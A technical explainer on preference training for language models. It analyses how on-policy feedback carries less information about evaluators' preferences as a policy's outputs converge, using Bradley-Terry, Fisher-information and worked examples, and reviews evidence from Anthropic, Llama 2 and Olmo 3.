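# How on-policy feedback loses information as the policy's outputs converge

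## How a model's own outputs become its feedback data

Preference training teaches a language model from judgments about its answers. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preference training as the second of three stages that turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and the third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers that have a definite solution, such as a sum or a piece of code.

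Developers often run preference training in rounds. The current model writes responses, an evaluator (a person, another model or a program) judges them, and developers use the judgments to train the next version of the model, which writes the responses for the next round. The model's tendencies therefore determine which responses the evaluator sees. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. During training, a policy's probability often concentrates on fewer distinct kinds of response, so new judgments cover a narrower range of responses than earlier ones did.

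### One round, step by step

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) chose prompts like "Write a metaphor about time" because language models repeatedly produce the same few images in response, usually a river in the case of time.

A round begins when the policy samples two responses, perhaps one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The evaluator says which is better, and that judgment is called a comparison. It is purely relative. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, and the winner only has to be less wrong. The comparison is also coarse. Anthropic's early labelling interface offered an eight-point scale for the strength of a preference, but Anthropic trained the reward model only on which response the labeller preferred.

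The developer then fits a reward model to many such comparisons. This is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs one number, the score of a response. To connect scores with comparisons, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

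If the river and thief responses have equal scores, the evaluator picks each half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, the evaluator picks it 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine the differences between scores.

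Next, the developer updates the policy to earn higher scores. Left unchecked, this would push the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a charge for straying from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

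The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. The number β sets the price of moving, and a small β makes movement cheap. This objective has an exact solution, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, take as the target of the whole process:

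$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the score shows that a response's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy, plus a constant shared by all responses to that prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so a developer can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy to predict the labels.

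The cycle then repeats with the new policy. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta typically ran it weekly, with crowdworkers talking to the latest model and supplying the next batch of comparisons. Lambert describes a similar schedule for commercial labelling, where a typical contract has six weeks of weekly deliveries and the early weeks go largely to calibration.

### On-policy and off-policy data

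On-policy data is feedback on responses that the current policy wrote. Off-policy data is feedback on responses written by other models, people, or much earlier versions of the same model. Meta used both for Llama 2. It began with about 1.5 million comparisons from open datasets, then added new comparisons of its own models' responses while keeping the open data in the mixture throughout.

The literature uses "on-policy" in two senses. In reinforcement learning, it means that the data for an update came from the latest version of the policy. Writers on preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Human labels rarely meet the strict standard, since the policy may have changed by the time a week's batch arrives. Both senses can apply in a single round. The policy may train on responses it just generated, while the reward model that scores them was trained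 on comparisons of an earlier version's responses.

The argument for on-policy data is that no finite set of comparisons can cover every response a model might write, and a reward model's scores become unreliable on kinds of response missing from its training data. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a curve adapted from earlier work by Gao and colleagues. The reward model is trained on the starting policy's responses, and at first the policy's score and its true quality rise together. As training continues, the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the score keeps rising after the true quality has stopped. Collecting new comparisons each round corrects the reward model on the kinds of response the policy now produces. Lambert calls the need for such data "not well documented", though he notes that the published accounts of early Claude models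 and Llama 2 fit it well.

On-policy comparisons correct the scores of responses the policy currently generates, but do much less for those it has stopped generating.

### Why the policy narrows

The formula for the optimal policy already implies a good deal of narrowing. Dividing its value for one response by its value for another gives their relative probability:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

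*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws two consequences from this ratio. Small differences in score become exponentially large differences in probability when β is small. If two responses have equal scores, training preserves their relative probability under the reference policy, however unbalanced it was.

Some invented numbers for the metaphor prompt show both effects. Suppose the reference policy compares time to a river in 50% of its responses, to a thief in 30% and to a loom in 20%. The river and the loom score 1.0 and the thief 0.8. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy uses the river 67.5% of the time, the loom 27% and the thief 5.5%. With β at 0.02, the thief appears in only about one response in 50,000, while the river is still two and a half times as common as the loom. If the loom's score then drops to 0.95,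 a difference that could easily be an error in the reward model, the river appears in almost 97% of responses at the same β of 0.02.

Repeated rounds can compound this. Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference policy throughout, but some methods replace it each round with the policy from the previous round. The small changes from each round then accumulate, so ten rounds with the same scores lead to the same policy as a single round with β a tenth as large.

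A controlled experiment supports this mechanism. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two defensible answers, such as one individualist and one collectivist, using a signal that always favoured the same side. More training or a weaker KL penalty made that side more dominant, even on topics left out of the training. The models also got worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer belonged to it. Prompting a narrowed policy for alternatives is therefore not a reliable way to recover them. The size of the effect may differ in deployed models, because the experiment used a deliberately one-sided signal, while commercial training mixes many signals. Dierking and colleagues also note that some narrowing is intended, since developers want good behaviour to be reliable.

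### How much policies narrow in practice

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy, meaning probability concentrated on a few options, as a known trait of RLHF models. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had noted it in 2022. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the SFT model and another 16 from the RLHF model. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and in meaning. The two models scored about the same on a third measure, based on whether outputs contradict or imply one another.

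However, their initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. A stronger KL penalty, which in theory holds the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, reduced diversity further. The formula describes the best policy under the objective, which a real training run may not reach.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, included the base model, which Kirk and colleagues had left out of their comparison. They followed the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, across 15 tasks from mathematics to story writing. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity. The "Instruct" model answers directly, while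 the "Think" model reasons at length before answering.

| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |

Preference training with DPO reduced output diversity a lot in one version of the model but very little in the Think version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. The Think version had already learned from the outputs of just two teacher models, which left little diversity for DPO to remove. In both versions, the largest loss came before training used any preference comparisons.

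Fortier and colleagues found the same on 100 open-ended prompts with Olmo 3 and an older family, Tülu 3. Responses were already close to paraphrases of one another after SFT, and later stages made them modestly more similar. They suspect that this similarity originates in the base model. In one test, they fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, one of which answered the time prompt with "Time is a sandwich". Given that prompt afterwards, the model still wrote about a river in 48% of its responses and had not adopted the sandwich metaphor. It took five to seven copies of the example for the model to adopt it. Preference training thus often starts from an already narrow policy and carries over its favoured responses.

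RLHF did not always narrow the outputs of OpenAI's 2022 models. On one prompt asking for a random number between 1 and 100, text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, had higher output entropy than its base model, code-davinci-002. It also did not reproduce the fixation on the number 97 that had helped give RLHF its reputation for narrowing outputs. That fixation belonged to text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples without reinforcement learning. These tests cover only the choice of the next word or number on a handful of prompts. Diversity across whole responses can behave differently, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two kinds of diversity in different ways. In the Olmo 3 stories, for example, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think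 model, on a scale where higher is more varied, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Findings about sameness also depend on how it is measured. Fortier and colleagues compared embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content, as Karouzos and colleagues did to measure similarity of meaning. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that embeddings of whole responses track human judgments of shared meaning only moderately, with a correlation of 0.42 against 0.61 for sentence-by-sentence matching. The paper applied 25 measures to five model families released between 2024 and 2026. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed each model's responses growing more alike, so the trend towards self-repetition does not depend on a single measure.

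### What narrowing might hide

A model's outputs sometimes become less varied only because it makes fewer errors. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety that came from wrong answers from the variety among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than a tenth of the drop in variety on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, which has no correct answers, judges preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though the finished models' stories were also far more alike.

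Suppose that after several rounds, nine in ten responses use the river metaphor. About four in five pairs then compare two river responses, so the evaluator's choices mostly teach the reward model which river response reads better. The score for the loom metaphor rests on a few old comparisons or on extrapolation from other prompts. If the evaluator likes rivers best, this gap may do no harm. If the evaluator would have preferred the loom, the new labels contain little evidence of it.

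## Calculating how much a comparison can reveal

Fisher information measures the evidence in an observation. For a comparison, it depends on how much the two responses differ and how evenly matched they are. Its average over the pairs a policy produces has an upper bound, which limits how much a reward model can learn from a round of labelling. This bound falls as the policy's outputs converge.

### The information in one comparison

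The calculation is easiest for a reward model that describes each response $y$ to a given prompt by a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, the response's features. One feature might be 1 if the response mentions a loom and 0 if it doesn't. In a reward model built on a language model, the features are the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. The score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(y) = \theta\cdot\phi(y)$$

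Here θ is the list of weights, one per feature, that represents what the evaluator values. The developer uses comparisons to estimate θ.

Take two responses with features $\phi$ and $\phi'$. The gap between their scores is $\Delta = \theta\cdot(\phi-\phi')$, and under the Bradley-Terry model the evaluator picks the first with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. Let $z$ be 1 if the evaluator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is $z\ln p + (1-z)\ln(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to the weights is $(z-p)(\phi-\phi')$. Fisher information is the average, over both possible labels, of this slope multiplied by itself. The average of $(z-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)$, which also equals $\sigma'(\Delta)$, the steepness of the logistic curve at Δ. One comparison therefore carries the information

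$$\mathcal{I}(y,y') = \sigma'(\Delta)\,(\phi-\phi')(\phi-\phi')^{\top}$$

The symbol ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a square table with one row and one column per feature. If a direction $v$ represents a combination of weights, the table gives the information about that combination as $\sigma'(\Delta)\,(v\cdot(\phi-\phi'))^2$. If $v$ includes only the loom weight, this information is zero unless exactly one of the two responses mentions a loom.

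Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this formula to choose which pairs to label. The steepness $\sigma'(\Delta)$ is 0.25 for two equally good responses, 0.20 for a gap of one point and 0.045 for a gap of three. They compare a pair with a large gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The other factor, $\phi-\phi'$, is larger when the two responses differ more.

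Information adds up across comparisons. With many comparisons, the inverse of the total information approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights, so four times the information halves the typical error.

### The ceiling set by the policy

In an on-policy round, both responses are independent draws from the same policy π. The steepness never exceeds one quarter, which gives a bound on the average information per comparison:

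$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[\mathcal{I}(y,y')\big] \;\preceq\; \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi-\phi')(\phi-\phi')^{\top}\big] \;=\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(\phi)$$

The sign ⪯ means "no larger in any direction", and $\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi)$ is the covariance of the features across the policy's responses to the prompt. The last step holds because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to analyse on-policy DPO. With many prompts, the relevant covariance is the average of the within-prompt covariances.

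If a feature never varies among the policy's responses, the right-hand side is zero for that feature, so comparisons carry no information about its weight, even with more labels or more careful evaluators.

The bound also gives a minimum number of labels. Suppose the loom feature is the only unknown and appears in a share $q$ of responses, so its variance is $q(1-q)$. Estimating its weight to within a standard error of half a point takes at least 50 labeled comparisons when $q$ is 20%, and at least 8,000 when $q$ is 0.1%. More are needed if many pairs are lopsided or if other weights are also unknown.

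Comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, whichever policy generates the responses. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) sets this level by convention, requiring scores to average zero under a fixed distribution of responses.

The derivation treats the features as fixed, but developers usually train the whole network. In that case, the same algebra works if $\phi(y)$ stands for the slope of the score with respect to all the network's parameters. Two identical texts have identical slopes, so comparing them still provides no information. The bound requires both responses to come independently from the same policy, so it doesn't apply when one comes from another source.

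### Duplicates, ties and missing responses

An evaluator's choices may split evenly because the two responses are nearly identical, or because they are quite different but equally good. The labels look alike in both cases, but the amount of information differs.

Suppose both responses compare time to a river in nearly the same words. Then $\phi-\phi'$ is close to zero, and so is the information the comparison gives about the weights, whichever response wins. A hundred such pairs would produce about fifty labels each way and leave the weights almost as uncertain as before. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) states that comparing an alternative with itself, where the difference is exactly zero, carries no information.

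Now suppose the evaluator sees a river response and a loom response and values them equally. Their features differ and the steepness is at its maximum, so the comparison is as informative as one with those features can be. If 100 such comparisons split 50–50, the score gap is within about 0.4 points of zero with 95% confidence, so the developer learns that this evaluator has no strong preference between the two images. If the policy later drops one of them, its responses become less varied, but this evaluator would judge them to be very little worse.

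If the policy never writes a response, that response never appears in a comparison, so the evaluator's preference about it goes unmeasured. Comparing two copies of the same response doesn't measure a preference either, though a tie between different responses does. Narrowing causes both problems at once, because as probability shifts from the loom response to the river response, the policy writes the loom less often and duplicates the river more often.

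### Why an unpredictable label can be uninformative

Fisher information measures how sensitive a label is to the weights, but ignores how much the developer already knows about them. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use a measure that takes existing knowledge into account. It is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or the amount by which the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights:

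$$I(z;\theta) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p_\theta]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(p_\theta)\big], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a reward model with weights θ assigns to the first response winning. The averages are over all reward models still plausible given the labels so far. $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a yes-or-no outcome is, with a maximum of 1 bit at $p=0.5$. The first term is how unpredictable the label is given current knowledge, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the developer knew the true weights. The table shows the calculation for four cases with two equally plausible reward models.

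| Predictions of the two models | Unpredictability now (bits) | Unpredictability if weights were known (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first three cases the developer can predict the label no better than a coin flip. The label does much to distinguish the models only when they confidently disagree. Houlsby and colleagues warn against choosing questions by the first term alone, because that can keep selecting cases near the boundary between two answers, or cases where the answers are mostly noise.

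Volume removal, a popular method in robotics, chooses the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most hypotheses about what a person wants. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that showing the person two identical movements is an optimal question under this method, even though the answer would reveal nothing. The method works in practice only because the search usually stops at some other question first. The paper's example of a poor question is whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

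For example, suppose a person is equally likely to like or dislike speed, and each extra metre per second raises or lowers the score by one point accordingly. Asking them to compare 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second gains 0.007 bits, while asking them to compare 4 and 6 gains 0.47 bits. The second question is also easier to answer. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the mutual information criterion to comparisons of language model responses.

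When the plausible reward models differ only slightly, the information gain in bits is roughly $0.72\,\sigma'(\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap between the two responses and the variance measures how much the models disagree about it. The variance is zero from the start if the responses are identical, because every reward model gives them a gap of zero. If the responses differ but have equal value, the variance starts out positive and shrinks as labels establish the tie.

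*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that a comparison yields at most 1 bit of information, and that the gain tends to fall as the reward model learns. A low gain can therefore mean that earlier labels have settled the question, but it can also mean that the policy has stopped producing pairs that could settle it.

### A worked example with three responses

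Suppose a policy writes response A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. After training, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001. If the reward model scores A 0.325 points above B and 0.51 above C, the formula for the optimal policy gives these new probabilities at β = 0.1. With a gap of 0.51 points, the evaluator would pick A over C only 62% of the time.

At first, 54% of pairs contain two different responses:

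$$1-(0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2) = 0.54$$

After training, 3.9% of pairs contain two different responses, and nearly all of those pairs compare A with B. The chance that a pair contains C and another response falls from $2\times0.1\times0.9 = 18\%$ to 0.2%. Getting 100 comparisons of C with another response therefore takes about 560 pairs before training and about 50,000 after. Getting 100 comparisons of B with C takes about 1,700 pairs before training and 2.6 million after.

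Detecting an error of this size takes roughly 100 comparisons. Suppose the evaluator likes A and C equally, and the 0.51-point gap is an error in the reward model. In 100 comparisons of A with C, A would win about 50 times instead of the predicted 62, with a standard error of 5. That would be reasonable evidence of an error, and the early policy would produce those 100 comparisons within a few hundred pairs.

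The fall matches the information bound. If C has its own feature, that feature's variance drops from 0.09 to about 0.001, the same factor of 90 by which the number of pairs rises.

Early labels remain informative after the policy narrows if the developer keeps using them. With 1,000 pairs per round, the first policy supplies about 180 comparisons that involve C, and the later policy about two per round. A reward model trained on all rounds still uses the first 180. The version of on-policy DPO that Kim and colleagues analyse fits each new policy only to the latest batch, so later fits don't use the early comparisons that involve C. They prove that on-policy data can nevertheless become more informative from round to round, assuming the target policy still varies in every feature direction.

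### How scores reach responses nobody sampled

A reward model can learn something about C without seeing it, because C shares features with other responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived the effect of one training step on the score of an unseen response $\bar y$. If $y^+$ beat $y^-$ in the comparison, and the features stay fixed, the score changes by

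$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\;\phi(\bar y)\cdot\big(\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-)\big)$$

where η is the step size and $g$ is the probability that the model had given to the wrong winner. The unseen response gains if its features resemble the winner's more than the loser's.

Suppose we describe the time metaphors with two invented features. The first is 1 if the image is an object and 0 if it is a person, and the second is 1 if the image is something people make by hand and 0 otherwise. The river is then (1, 0), the thief (0, 0) and the loom (1, 1). When the evaluator prefers the river to the thief, the difference in features is (1, 0), so the loom's score rises as much as the river's. That is useful if the evaluator generally prefers objects to people in such metaphors. However, the gap between the loom's score and the river's depends entirely on the second weight, and comparing rivers with thieves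 provides no information about that weight.

The same holds for any number of features. Comparisons can measure the gap between an unsampled response and a sampled one only if their feature difference is a combination of differences among the sampled responses. Otherwise, the score depends on the starting weights and the assumptions built into the model and its training.

The type of reward model also matters. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary explicit reward models with DPO's implicit ones, which use the policy's own probabilities as scores. Their prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and four handwritten responses expressing agreement were always preferred to four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit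 models were right about 2% of the time.

That is far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one word can lower that of a possible replacement, even a synonym. An implicit reward model may therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the winner. The experiment was artificial, however. Explicit models also lost accuracy when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated ordinary chat responses. When the subject changed, such as from chat to mathematics or code, implicit models did about as well as explicit ones or better.

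Other tests measure how well scoring carries over to unfamiliar responses. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when random words replaced some of those in the responses. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a model that predicts how an AI agent's attempt at a task will turn out. Training it on attempts by two language models instead of one raised its score on attempts by a third, unseen model from 0.795 to 0.835, compared with about 0.86 for models whose attempts it had trained on. All the models worked on the same tasks, so the gain came from the variety of their attempts. But on unfamiliar benchmarks, the trained version did no better than an untrained one.

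Reward models can also agree on familiar responses and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on data like their training set but diverged on other data. They disagreed most when they were pretrained separately, while those that shared pretraining tended to share errors. This is a problem for mutual information estimates, which depend on a realistic set of plausible reward models. If every model in the set makes the same mistake about looms, the estimated gain is zero for a comparison that would expose the mistake.

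*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that, in small simulated environments, the data barely constrained rewards outside the sampled situations, and neural reward models sometimes gave spuriously high scores there. A reward model can score an unsampled response using features it shares with sampled ones, but the score may be little better than a guess.

### Information, gradient and quality

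Narrowing can also weaken the signal that trains the policy, which is a separate effect from the loss of information about the evaluator. The policy learns from a gradient, the direction and size of the change that would raise its average score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate the size of this gradient to reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses:

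$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

If the variance is small, the gradient is small too. As the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

For the linear reward model, reward variance equals $\theta^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi)\,\theta$, which uses the same covariance as the information bound, but only in the direction of the current weights. A fully narrowed policy has neither a gradient from the scores nor informative comparisons. In other cases, the size of the gradient doesn't necessarily match how much a comparison would reveal. If a reward model scores the river and the loom equally because it has never seen them compared, the policy gets no gradient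 towards either, even though a comparison would be very informative. The gradient is strong if hundreds of labels have already established a two-point gap, but one more label adds very little information.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't determine the gradient either. One that scores three responses 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may rank them perfectly and still train the policy very slowly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that an imperfect reward model with more widely spread scores could train a policy better than the true reward did. A developer can strengthen the gradient by multiplying all scores by ten, which raises their variance a hundredfold but adds no information about what the evaluator wants.

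Quality is the average score the evaluator would give the policy's responses if all the true scores were known. It can rise while information and gradient fall. In the example, let the reward model's scores for A, B and C be 1.0, 0.675 and 0.49. The table compares the policy before and after narrowing.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on information about C, per comparison | 0.045 | 0.0005 |
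| Reward variance | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| Average quality if all three scores are correct | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Average quality if C's true score is 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The last row is worrying because the reward model badly underrates C, the best response, yet average quality still improves because the policy moves from B to A. A developer who tracks only average quality would see steady progress. With the correct score for C and the same β of 0.1, the optimal policy would write C about 96% of the time and reach an average quality of 1.48.

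## Measuring whether new comparisons still carry information

Developers can't determine the information bound from a training run, because nobody knows exactly which features the evaluator cares about. They do record how often the reward model correctly predicts the evaluator's choices, how strongly the evaluator preferred the winner, and how far apart the two outputs' scores were. Over successive rounds, these measures often change as expected when outputs converge: accuracy falls, near-ties become more common, and score gaps shrink.

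Near-ties would also become more common if the policy had improved, since two good responses are hard to choose between even when they have little in common. Labels alone aren't enough to tell whether a near-tie is between copies or between good alternatives, so most published records fit either explanation.

### Falling accuracy in Anthropic's online data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an early, detailed record of how Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000, the base data, came from a model that had not yet had preference training. The next 52,000 came from rejection sampling, in which the model usually wrote 16 candidates and an early reward model picked the best. The last 22,000, the online data, came mostly from RLHF models that Anthropic updated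 about once a week for five weeks.

Bai and colleagues warned that the policy's falling entropy would limit the diversity of the online data. To partly offset this, they gave crowdworkers several snapshots of the policy at once, from different points in training and different rounds. They wrote that this would "perhaps" improve diversity, but did not report how similar the paired responses were.

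Their final reward model, trained on all three datasets, predicted 74% of held-out choices in the base data, 70% in the rejection-sampled data and 67% in the online data. They took the decline as a sign that the responses had improved and were therefore harder to tell apart, which made them optimistic about online training.

In a related test, they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. They gave three reasons: judging sophisticated responses may take more skill, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The last reason would apply even to a perfect reward model. If every pair had the same score gap, a perfect model would be right 74% of the time at a gap of 1.05 points and 67% at 0.71. The whole decline could therefore occur if the typical gap shrank by a third.

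A smaller gap doesn't by itself make a comparison less informative. The steepness factor in the Fisher information would rise from 0.19 to 0.22 as accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much the responses' features differ.

Anthropic's dataset also leaves out the most ambiguous cases, because Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest preference rating. The 67% therefore covers only pairs on which the crowdworker had at least a moderate preference, and the accuracy figures don't show whether near-ties became more common.

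They then tested the value of the newer data more directly by training two policies that differed only in their data. One used 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used a dataset of the same size with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the about 29,000 comparisons of newer responses were more useful than the base comparisons they replaced.

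This is good evidence that fresh comparisons helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the online data, since half of the replacement data came from rejection sampling. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have favoured later labels. They ran the test once at the end rather than every week, so we can't tell whether the fifth week's labels were as useful as the first week's.

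### Near-ties in Llama 2's weekly batches

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches of human comparisons, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Annotators rated the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure, and Meta kept the near-ties in this last category. Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose "dramatically", while the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that the newer models often gave annotators two equally good responses.

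That is plausible, but the prompts and the length of the responses also changed. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. Reward model scores for responses to each batch's prompts fell over time, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to the harder prompts. Some of the late near-ties may therefore have been between two equally mediocre answers. The average response also grew from 159 tokens (words or parts of words) to 259, and longer texts may be harder to compare.

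Meta sampled the two responses in each pair from different variants of the model, with different amounts of randomness, which makes exact duplicates less likely. But the variants may still have converged on similar answers, and you couldn't tell from the ratings alone.

The ratings do show how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. Meta's helpfulness reward model had these accuracies on the helpfulness test set:

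| Annotator's rating of the winner | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

Suppose these four ratings make up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of an early batch, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a late one. Overall accuracy then drops from 68% to 62%, even though the reward model's accuracy within each rating hasn't changed. To tell whether a reward model is getting worse, developers need to compare accuracy within each rating.

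The 54.7% on near-ties is barely better than guessing, and the labels are probably part of the reason. When three raters compared finished models on about 4,000 prompts, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was at the lower end when the two models had similar win rates.

However, Touvron and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy was still improving as weekly data accumulated, so the later batches as a whole were still useful. But the last batch was 45 times the size of the first, so the value of each label could have fallen substantially without accuracy levelling off.

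#### What the averages missed

Up to the third RLHF version, Meta fine-tuned each version of its model only on the best responses sampled from the previous one. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, even though the models were improving overall. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

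Meta's staff discovered the problem by examining the model's outputs. The immediate cause was the choice of fine-tuning examples, but a loss like this also affects later labels, because annotators can seldom prefer a good rhyme if the policy seldom writes one. Meta could fix the problem because it had kept the old samples.

Touvron and colleagues also report a more direct sign of concentration. Temperature controls randomness in sampling, and values above 1 make unlikely words more likely. They drew up to 100 responses per prompt at several temperatures and recorded the highest reward model score. The best temperature changed during training, and for the RLHF model it was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 responses. A more concentrated policy would need more randomness, whereas better responses alone wouldn't obviously require it. However, the best responses were chosen by reward model score,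 so the test can't show whether people would have agreed.

### Shrinking score gaps

Measuring score gaps requires no new labels. At successive points in RLHF training, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the current policy and subtracted one reward model score from the other. The variance of these differences shrank as training continued. They concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish between responses as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data.

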